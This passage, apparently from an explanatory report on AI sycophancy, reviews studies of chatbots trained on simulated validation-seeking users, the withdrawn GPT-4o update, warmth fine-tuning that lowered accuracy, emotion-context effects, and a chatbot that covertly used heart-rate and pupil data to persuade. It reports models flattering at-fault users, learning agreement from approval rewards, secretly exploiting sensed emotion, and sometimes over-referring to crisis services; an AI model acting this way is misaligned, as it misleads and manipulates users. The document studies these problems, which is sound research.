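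Reddit verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because the commenters heard only one side of the story and must sometimes have been wrong. But all the models were tested on the same posts and verdicts, so mistaken verdicts can't explain why endorsement rose with the share of validation-seekers.

### Discrimination and criterion

A model might endorse more at-fault posters for two reasons. It may have become worse at distinguishing who is at fault, or it may distinguish this as accurately as before but take the poster's side on weaker evidence.

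Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study such decisions, separates the two. Suppose the model gives each poster an internal score for innocence and endorses everyone above a cut-off. The scores of not-at-fault posters form one bell curve, and those of at-fault posters form another with the same width but a lower average. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. When c is lower, the model endorses more posters of both kinds.

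Let H be the rate of endorsing not-at-fault posters, F the rate of endorsing at-fault posters, and z(p) the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The original Qwen model endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters and 34% of at-fault ones. Since z(0.61) is 0.28 and z(0.34) is −0.41, c is about 0.07 and d′ is about 0.69, which is weak discrimination. Given one poster of each kind, a judge with this d′ would pick the not-at-fault one about 69% of the time.

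Now suppose that endorsement of at-fault posters rises to 50%. What this says about the model depends on what happens to the others.

| | Endorses not-at-fault | Endorses at-fault | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Same discrimination, lower bar | 0.755 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.35 |
| Poorer discrimination | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.14 |

The trained models followed the pattern in the middle row. In the runs with RLVER's default mix, endorsement of not-at-fault posters also rose, from 61% to 67–78%. For each 50-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, c fell by 0.46 with the Qwen judge and 0.69 with Gemma. Discrimination didn't fall and may have risen slightly, by 0.12 and 0.06 respectively. The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, and one pair of rates per run isn't enough to confirm that.

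So the models had become more lenient without losing whatever ability they had to tell who was at fault. This leniency still makes their support less informative to the person who receives it. If equal numbers of posters were at fault and not at fault, 36% of those the original model endorses would be at fault, compared with 40% in the middle row of the table.

Training left such a model's ability to tell right from wrong intact, so teaching it more about right and wrong may not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest working on the criterion instead.

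### Asking for honesty

Asking the chatbot for the truth made almost no difference to its flattery. The researchers tested this by adding a request to the posts, such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 0.11 with the request and 0.13 without it. The request blocked an estimated 13% of the increase, but the uncertainty range runs from −18% to 34%, so it may have blocked none.

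Part of the reason is that the request had little effect even before training, lowering the original model's endorsement of at-fault posters by less than four percentage points. Training mainly raised endorsement when the safeguard was already weak. Larger models may respond better to such requests, but the experiment didn't include any.

Other posts ended with a request for reassurance. Endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose about three quarters as much as endorsement of those who asked for reassurance. Training with validation-seeking users had therefore also changed how the model treated people who explicitly wanted honesty instead.

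### Why hidden wishes average out

The simulated users never stated their hidden intentions. A classifier that tried to infer them from the users' opening messages reached a balanced accuracy of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. The model therefore had to find replies that did well on average across users it could barely tell apart.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't available to the system learning from it. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The developers ask users whether they like seeing information about a grant for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This benefits most students slightly, but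 those who need the grant lose a great deal.

The kind of feedback determines what sort of average the system learns. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pairwise choices ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. A model fitted to numerical scores by ordinary regression learns the mean score. The difference matters when a minority cares more than the majority. Suppose that a quarter of users score an endorsement 0.5 higher than a candid reply, and the rest score it 0.1 lower. The average gain from endorsing is

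0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.05,

so training on numerical scores favours endorsement. If the same users had to choose between the two replies, candour would win 75% of the time. RLVER's emotion scores are numerical, so a delighted minority can outweigh a mildly disappointed majority.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much a gap in reward changes behaviour. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward and β is how hard training pushes. If every endorsement of a given poster earns r₁ and every other reply earns r₀, the odds of endorsement are multiplied by

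e^(β(r₁ − r₀)).

Replies of each kind earn a range of rewards. Under light training, the change in the model depends only on the difference between the two kinds' average rewards, but under heavy training, rare replies with very high rewards can cause most of the change. The change is also largest where the original model was about equally likely to give either kind of reply, and disputes between friends or relatives often leave room for doubt.

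This helps to explain why endorsement rises steadily with the share of validation-seekers. Endorsement did not rise without them, so we can assume that other users are indifferent between endorsement and candour. If validation-seekers make up a share s of users and each scores endorsement g higher than candour, endorsement scores sg higher on average. The odds of endorsing an at-fault poster, which start at 0.34/0.66, are then multiplied by e^(βgs). Setting βg to 1.3 makes the endorsement rate 50% when half the users are validation-seekers. The same value predicts 38% at a share of 12%, and 41% at RLVER's default mix. The rate therefore rises about 3 points for every 10 points of share, in line with the Qwen judge's figure. Because βg is adjustable, this match is easier to achieve than it looks, but it shows that simple averaging could produce an effect of roughly this shape and size.

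RLVER's pool also contains 132 characters who want help reflecting or a critical analysis, slightly more than the 123 who want validation or praise. Even so, the model's endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92% during training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model rarely tried challenging anyone, so training had few candid replies to reinforce.

### A reward that ignores the emotion score

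The problem may come from using an emotion score as the reward. To test this, the researchers instead used a language model's rating of the whole conversation, from 1 to 10. The model could not see the character's hidden intention or emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement.

The effect was smaller with the new rating, but still present. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, models trained with 50% validation-seekers endorsed them 13 points more often than models trained with none, compared with 17 points under the emotion reward. The new rating wasn't biased towards endorsement in general, since models trained on it without validation-seekers stayed close to the original model.

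This is probably because the rater could still read what the characters wrote. Someone who is told they did nothing wrong sends relieved and grateful messages, which make the conversation look successful. The new ratings correlated with the emotion scores at 0.76. Users' emotions therefore still affect the reward after the emotion score is removed, which matters for developers who avoid emotion sensing but train on apparent satisfaction.

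The researchers also considered whether models trained with more validation-seekers were more agreeable only because they had drifted further from the original model. Among models that had drifted equally far by a standard measure, those trained with more validation-seekers still endorsed more at-fault posters. In the runs without validation-seekers, no checkpoint's endorsement rate changed by more than 3 points, however far the checkpoint had drifted.

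An emotional reward may still have other drawbacks when no user is seeking validation. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model mainly to write replies that scored highly for empathy. It became more empathetic and slightly more sycophantic. It also recalled fewer facts correctly, and under pressure it more often contradicted what it otherwise reported believing. This was a single run, so some of the change may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' runs without validation-seekers don't contradict these results, because they tested whether the model endorsed people in disputes, not how well it recalled facts.

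### When users state what they want

Zhang and colleagues then gave the model each character's goal during training, either in its instructions or in the user's first message. With RLVER's default mix, the model endorsed at least 96% of posters who stated a validation-seeking goal, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters who stated another goal less often than the original model did, by 5 to 31 percentage points depending on the run.

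Williams and colleagues found the same behaviour when background notes identified susceptible users. The separation wasn't perfect, and at-fault posters who asked for honesty still received about 3 points more endorsement than they did from the original model.

Neither kind of training made the model's endorsement of users depend more on whether they were at fault. When users' goals were hidden, the model became more lenient with everyone. When the goals were stated, it endorsed users who wanted validation almost regardless of what they had done. Knowing more about users would therefore not by itself make such a chatbot more honest. Emotion sensing might have the same effect as stated goals if it revealed which users hoped for reassurance, though the experiment used no sensors.

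It is also unclear what kind of cue is enough for a chatbot to learn to target certain users. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target users who liked red. Zhang and colleagues tried a meaningless tag that identified each type of user, and saw no targeting. But they ran this experiment only once, and the model had learned a different way to earn reward, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

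### Tests that missed the change

A developer who checked these models with standard tests would probably have noticed nothing. On the emotional validation measure from the test suite that supplied the Reddit posts, the trained models scored between 8 points lower and 2 points higher than the original. The measure counts most warm replies as validating, even those that tell the poster they were at fault, so it does little to distinguish them from warm replies that deny the fault.

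The Qwen models' scores on SycophancyEval, a common test of whether models give in to users' opinions, changed by no more than about 4 points, although their endorsement of at-fault posters had risen by 6 to 25 points. SycophancyEval measures, for example, whether a model abandons an answer when the user says "are you sure?", which is quite different from judging a quarrel. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the original model scored 50 and the trained ones scored between 48 and 58, with no clear relationship to the share of validation-seekers.

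These tests may be good at measuring what they were built to measure. To detect a threshold shift, a test needs to report separate results for cases where the user is at fault and cases where the user isn't. Zhang and colleagues also recommend including users who ask for honesty, since a developer might otherwise assume that asking for honesty works.

### Models that developers have released

If empathy training often has this effect, it should appear in models that other teams have published. Zhang and colleagues compared each of seven such models with the model it was trained from, using posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. They discarded one model because about a fifth of its replies were cut off.

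Five of the remaining six models endorsed these posters more often than their base models did, according to both judges. The sixth, MINT-4B, showed no rise according to the Qwen judge and a barely detectable one according to the Gemma judge. Kardia-R1 had by far the largest reported rise, from 30% to 64% according to Qwen. The rise for a version of RLVER was only 3 points according to Qwen and 6 according to Gemma.

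Before the test, the researchers predicted in writing that both the RLVER version and MINT-4B would show the effect. Only RLVER did, so the prediction failed. Five out of six is still suggestive, but the released models differ from their base models in training data, reward and algorithm, and any of these could have caused the change. The controlled runs are much better evidence that the mix of users matters.

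### How far the result reaches

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments involved real users. RLVER's characters follow scripts that specify which replies will please them, and real people are less consistent. Someone who wants reassurance may later resent having received it. Simulators can also be biased. *EIBench* (2026), a later test of how well chatbots manage users' emotions, found that its simulators favoured their own models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Qwen3.6 played the users and judged the replies of a model from the same family. But the effect was even larger when Gemma was the judge, and all ten runs shared the same simulator, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the trend. With a third, more lenient judge, GLM-4, the increase was smaller, at about 1 point per 10 points of share for posters who asked for honesty.

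In datasets of preferred answers, which developers use to train chatbots, Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that real feedback also tends to reward validation and similar behaviour. The finding doesn't establish how many real users seek validation, or how strongly they would reward a chatbot for siding with them when they are at fault.

The controlled experiments also used small models from 2024. Two runs with Llama-3.1-8B and 50% validation-seekers gave similar results, with increases of 18 to 22 points for at-fault posters who asked for honesty. One Llama run without validation-seekers also showed a 6-point increase, so part of the change in that model had another cause. Larger models might recognise what each user wants from subtler hints, which could lead to more targeting and less of a general shift. The test covered only personal disputes, so it provides little evidence about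 whether a chatbot trained this way would also approve a bad investment or a wrong diagnosis.

### Choosing the users

Developers who train a chatbot on simulated users have to decide what those users want, and the experiment shows that this choice affects how readily the chatbot takes people's side. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should audit and report the mix of preferences, much as they would a reward function. For a chatbot that learns from real people, the equivalent would be finding out whose reactions are in the data. People who enjoy agreement may chat for longer or leave more ratings, which would give them a disproportionate influence on training.

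Removing validation-seekers from the pool worked for the Qwen model, but it isn't obviously a good solution. Some people who want to hear that they did nothing wrong really did nothing wrong, and a chatbot should be able to tell them so. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding users who reward the chatbot for challenging them. Since RLVER's pool already included many users who wanted reflection or criticism, this might help only if the model tries candid replies often enough to learn that these users prefer them. A developer could encourage this by training the model on examples of kind but candid replies before reinforcement learning.

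It may also be hard for a model to learn to be candid without upsetting people. All 15 models in *EIBench* scored below zero in scenarios that tested how they managed boundaries, meaning the simulated users ended in a worse state than they began. A reward that depends on the user's mood would penalise attempts at candour until the model became good at them.

Another option is to penalise endorsement directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. Zhang and colleagues tried penalties of their own design, and the results varied from run to run. One penalty, which applied only to endorsing users who were at fault, eliminated endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and failed in a third. They did not test the exact penalty that Shapira and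 colleagues derived.

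## Sycophancy without emotion sensing: the GPT-4o update and the Oxford warmth experiments

Chatbots can become sycophantic without measuring users' emotions. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. When OpenAI described how it had trained the model, it mentioned ratings but no emotion sensing. A year later, researchers at Oxford reported that training chatbots to sound warmer made them less accurate. Both cases help to distinguish the effects that emotion sensing might add from those that occur without it.

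### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

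OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

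An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply wins when

0.4w > 0.2(1 − w),

which means that w must be above one third. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 would reverse which reply the training favours, even though the primary signal still prefers candour as much as before.

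The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

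### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test questions. The results for this update generally looked good, but none of the tests that informed the decision to release it specifically tracked sycophancy. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn and could earn by flattery.

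Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates.

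### A gap in mean reward

The model of training that Shapira and colleagues developed, which helped to explain the effect of validation-seekers, also shows when people's ratings will increase sycophancy. If a user states a false belief, the effect of light training depends on the gap in mean reward between replies that agree and replies that correct the user:

Δ = E[r | agrees] − E[r | corrects],

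where r is the reward and the averages cover the replies that the model would give before this training. Agreement becomes more common if Δ is positive and less common if it is negative.

The gap originates in the comparisons that people make between agreeing and correcting replies. For the standard kind of reward model, and provided that it can represent people's preferences accurately, Δ is positive when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply are positive. This is not the same as agreement winning most comparisons. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, people choose the agreeing reply with probability 0.6, and in the tenth, where the agreement is outrageous, with probability 0.01. The agreeing reply wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are

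0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09,

so the reward model favours correction. A few strong objections can outweigh a general mild liking for agreement.

People may choose replies that agree with the user because those replies seem more supportive, or because they themselves share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person judging the replies also wrote the prompt. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, as would smiles and other implicit feedback.

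To see how common these gaps are, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong answer or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several ordinary replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and reduced it on the others. Because correcting replies scored higher on most questions, a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the large minority on which training makes the model more sycophantic.

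Sycophancy can also arise before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models from different stages of training. Even the base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants, shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt. They shifted further when the prompt attributed the answer to a professor rather than to a stranger who is usually wrong.

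By contrast, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version gave up more of them. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave up the most correct answers after training on example answers, and fewer after the preference training that followed. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage. Better ratings might therefore stop preference training from amplifying agreement, but they wouldn't remove the tendency to agree that a model had learned earlier.

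### Training models to sound warmer

In the Oxford experiments, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style. They used no user ratings. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces the instructions, which told GPT-4o to write as the user's closest and most supportive friend, validating the user's feelings but preserving every factual detail.

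The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o to imitate these replies. They compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common falsehoods, medical questions and requests involving disinformation. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), published under the same title, most models asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack say that it is a hoax, but a warm one might answer that it is fascinating how coughing can sometimes provide relief.

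Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. In a regression that controlled for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. These increases are substantial, given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as the user saying they felt down. In some versions, the user suggested a wrong answer as well.

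| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Each figure is the warm models' error rate minus the original models' under the same conditions. Some rows overlap. The 8.9 for emotions is an average across sadness, anger and happiness. If the figure for sadness is 11.9, the other two must average about 7.4, the same as with no emotion, so sadness accounts for almost all of the emotional effect. Similarly, admiration or deference lowers the relationship average.

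The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages. That range must describe the worse combinations of model, task and message.

The reason sadness and deference have opposite effects is uncertain. Perhaps people writing to someone sad often avoid contradicting them, and the models have learned this from human text. A user who defers to the model may seem more willing to be corrected.

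### Whether warmth was to blame

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length lowered the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

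The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models did not show the same loss of accuracy, with error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing the original models to be warm also tended to make them less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

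Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They rebuilt the training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained two versions of each of three models with about eight billion parameters, one on the warm replies and one on the original replies. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on trivia fell by about 7 points in both versions. On common falsehoods, it fell by 6 points with the warm replies and 7 with the originals, and on medical questions it fell by 5 with both. For these models, most of the drop in accuracy seems to have come from training on the conversations rather than from the warmth of the replies.

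The two results may be compatible. Shi and colleagues used only small models, which seem to be more easily damaged by fine-tuning, whereas the three models in the cold experiment were much larger. Cold replies also differ from unaltered ones, because learning to be direct could improve accuracy and hide some general damage from fine-tuning. The difference between warm and cold models is well supported, but nobody has yet trained the larger models on unaltered replies, so it is unclear how much of the 7.4 points comes from warmth alone.

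Both explanations allow for an assistant that is kind and accurate. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts, it answered trivia questions more accurately than under any of their other instructions. Telling it to be warm throughout lowered its accuracy from 73% to 62%.

### What detecting sadness might change

Suppose the woman with dwindling savings asks a warm assistant a medical question and says nothing about how she feels. If the assistant receives information from her voice that she is sad, it may be in the condition where warm models make the most errors. The same information may also help it identify that she needs particular care.

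Assistants can already detect a good deal of emotion from text alone. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that even a one-billion-parameter model recognises emotionally significant messages almost perfectly when they contain no emotion words. A camera or microphone would help mainly when the user's words give no hint of emotion.

Suppose a warm model classifies 5% of its users as sad from what they write, and adding a camera raises this to 20%. If detected sadness has the same effect as stated sadness, the average number of extra errors per 100 questions rises only from 7.7 to 8.3. But the whole increase falls on the users newly classified as sad, who each get about 4.5 more wrong answers per 100 questions, even if the classification is mistaken.

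Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, came closest to testing such an assistant. They gave seven models Reddit posts about personal conflicts and controversial opinions. Each model first evaluated the post as a stranger's, then replied to it as the user's own. Even without emotional information, the replies to the user left out 28% to 46% of the criticisms of people's conduct that the models had made when the post was presented as a stranger's. Some were presumably left out because the first prompt asked for an evaluation and the second did not.

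The researchers then added information about the user's recent mood, either in the system prompt, where an assistant might store a sensor reading, or as an earlier remark by the user. Most models became more reluctant to criticise, especially when the user was lonely or distressed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sycophancy on the conflicts rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. The posts and the form of the request were the same, so the mood information must have caused the change. The models often avoided the issue without endorsing what the user had done. This is less harmful than approval, but the user still does not get the criticism.

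Newer models show the effect when people ask for advice. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six models with simulated users who announced risky plans, such as leaving a job to write full-time with 500 followers and $75 a month in income. The facts and number of messages stayed the same, but some users expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. When they did, average endorsement of the plan rose from 19 to 32 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose in five of the six models, including GPT-5.5 (from 8 to 21) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 25 to 48).

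Some of this may be reasonable. One distressed user said she could breathe only when she wrote, which is a reason to change jobs as well as an expression of feeling. But $75 a month is still not enough to live on, and all the plans rested on similarly weak evidence.

The sixth model, Claude Opus 4.8, went from 10 to 7, a change that could be due to chance. Shin and colleagues report that it treated signs of vulnerability as a reason to be more cautious. This is good evidence that a capable model can notice distress without becoming more agreeable, although each model had only 18 conversations of each type.

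Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) also found evidence, in *Lost in Delusion*, that detection can help. They simulated long conversations in which users became increasingly distressed and eventually talked about harming themselves or others. They then told four open models to assess the user's distress before each reply. This lowered the odds of a reply that enabled harm by 64% and nearly doubled the odds of one that directed the user to help.

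The reduction in enabling harm almost disappeared when the distress involved a delusion, such as a belief that self-harm had a spiritual purpose. The odds ratio for enabling harm was 0.36 in ordinary distress, but delusion multiplied it by 2.69, to 0.97. The models still detected the distress, rating it as moderate in at least 88% of the final messages with or without a delusion, but then often accepted the user's account of what it meant. Assessing delusions and planning a response reduced how often the models confirmed them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely confirmed a delusion even without these steps.

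Models can also be too cautious. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. In the same experiment, emotional remarks made the models slightly less sycophantic on a standard test.

So emotion detection can make an assistant more indulgent, more careful or too careful, depending on how developers train it to respond. In these experiments, the model was either told the emotion or had to find it in the text, without a sensor, so they don't show what happens when an assistant acts on a doubtful reading of someone's face.

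### Rewarding longer-run well-being

If immediate approval is a poor target, developers could try to reward what happens to people later. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. *Position* goes further and proposes that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Well-being differs from satisfaction because someone may be satisfied with an assistant that helps them put off a necessary decision.

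In the proposed mode, users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them as a coach. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement by referring to the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could always overrule it. Ordinary preference training would continue for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge the result straight away.

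The main difficulty is measuring success. The proposal is to ask volunteers days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals, and to give them established questionnaires on life satisfaction. If an assistant had falsely told the woman that her savings would last until October, a follow-up in September would reveal the error, but her relieved smile at the time would not.

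Such surveys are much better suited to comparing two models than to judging a single reply. Suppose one model improves life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations more than another. By a standard formula, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 6,300 people in each group, which a large company could manage. If a single reply accounts for a fiftieth of that improvement, detecting its effect takes 2,500 times as many people, or almost 16 million per group. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply or conversation. The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't, and the answers are private.

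*Position* describes three ways to get more frequent scores. The least resource-intensive is to reward features of replies that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. Another is to train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The most resource-intensive is to compare whole conversations once the outcomes are known. The first two also rely on stand-ins for well-being, and training could exploit their errors just as it exploits errors in approval ratings. Even accurate reports of regret can mislead, since someone like Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist, may never regret it.

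Another question is who decides what counts as a good life. Letting users choose the mode and overrule the assistant reduces the risk of paternalism, but the proposal concedes that default settings and labels can still steer them. It recommends using follow-ups first to evaluate models, and training on them only once researchers have validated them. Even evaluation alone would measure how users fared after giving a thumbs-up, which OpenAI's A/B test did not do.

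## A chatbot that secretly read heart rate and pupils while persuading

An assistant can misuse a reading of someone's feelings even if it learned nothing from users' reactions in training. It can estimate the user's state in the middle of a conversation and adjust its next sentence. A helpful assistant would use the signal s to choose the answer a with the highest expected value to the user, E[U(a) | s]. A persuader uses it to choose the one that maximises

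P(M | a, s),

where M means that the user moves towards the persuader's position. The user's wishes don't appear in this formula, so a more accurate sensor helps only the persuader.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has access to people's heart rate and pupil size without their knowledge.

### Four conversations in a headset

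The researchers recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university. Participants rated their agreement with 20 statements about subjects such as education and the cost of living from 1 to 7, and picked four on which they held a clear view. They then put on a virtual reality headset and discussed each statement aloud with a chatbot for six to eight minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by 2026 standards, and the researchers instructed it to argue the opposite side in at most two sentences at a time. After each conversation, participants rated the statement again and scored the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

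The headset has a built-in heart-rate sensor and eye cameras, so nothing visible changed when the researchers switched sensing on or off. With sensing on, the chatbot received heart and pupil data for each turn, plus instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. With sensing off, it received neither.

Each participant had one conversation of each kind before learning about the sensing. The experimenter then announced that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupils, and they had one more conversation of each kind. So in one of the later conversations, participants believed the chatbot was reading signals it never received.

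While the sensing was secret, it raised the average persuasiveness rating from 2.33 to 3.75, a gain of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). The higher rating is still just below the middle of the scale. After the sensing was announced, the gain was 0.33 points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers measured changes of opinion across both halves of the session, leaving out three conversations in which the participant started out neutral. People moved at least one point towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing on (53%) and 12 of 46 with it off (26%). They moved away from it in six conversations of each kind. So sensing seems to have slightly shifted some people who would otherwise not have moved, without pushing more people away. On average, it was associated with an extra 0.57 points of movement. The study found no clear sign that the announcement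 reduced this effect, but it was so small that it could easily have missed a reduction.

Participants' ratings of the chatbot didn't always match whether their opinions changed. One said its points were quite valid but had not changed their mind, because they already held a very strong view. Participants reported slightly more negative feelings with sensing on (p = 0.050) and no significant change in positive feelings, so flattery probably doesn't explain why the chatbot was persuasive.

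### The data or the instructions

The two versions of the chatbot differed in both their data and their instructions, so the main experiment can't show which one mattered. A smaller, earlier test separated the two. Five people supplied 63 remarks, each paired with an elevated heart rate and a report of the emotion they felt. Four specialists in human-computer interaction then judged replies to these remarks without knowing how the researchers had produced them. The table shows how often, out of 252 judgements, a specialist thought the reply adapted to the speaker's emotion.

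| | Signal supplied | No signal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use the signal | 251 (99.6%) | 38 (15.1%) |
| No instruction | 7 (2.8%) | 18 (7.1%) |

The signal alone produced no noticeable adaptation, and the instruction alone produced only a little. Together they produced visible adaptation almost every time. This does not show that the heart and pupil data were essential to the persuasion, because the specialists were looking for adaptation to emotion, and the chatbot may have persuaded people through some other change in its style.

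One such change is visible in the transcripts: on average, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with it off. Conversations with sensing on were also about three quarters of a turn shorter. In one of them, the chatbot asserted that relying on AI tools weakens students' independent learning. In a conversation with sensing off, it asked whether the value of art is limited to human creation. An instruction to choose a tone might make a model more assertive regardless of the user's heart rate.

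A version with the instructions but no data would have helped settle this. Giving the chatbot another participant's signals would have been a better test, because it would have had the same instructions and equally realistic numbers but no information about the person it was talking to. If that version had been just as persuasive, the sensors would have contributed nothing beyond a prompt to adapt.

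The signals may have contained little information about emotion. For each turn, the chatbot received the standard deviation of the person's heart rate and pupil size, a measure of how much each varied, along with their averages at rest. A steadily racing heart would therefore look much the same as a steadily slow one. The measurements also included time when participants were speaking, which itself affects heart rate, and pupils respond to light and mental effort as well as emotion. Wei and colleagues describe the signals as ambiguous context, and they did not test whether the chatbot's guesses about people's states were right.

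### What telling people changes

The announcement always came halfway through, so its effects are hard to separate from those of time. Adjusted for sensing, the average persuasiveness ratings of the four conversations were 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12. The sudden drop after the second conversation fits the announcement better than gradual boredom, but doesn't prove that the announcement caused it. The smaller benefit of sensing in the second half may also be partly an artefact of the rating scale, which starts at 1. Once average ratings had fallen to about 2, the version without sensing had little room to score lower.

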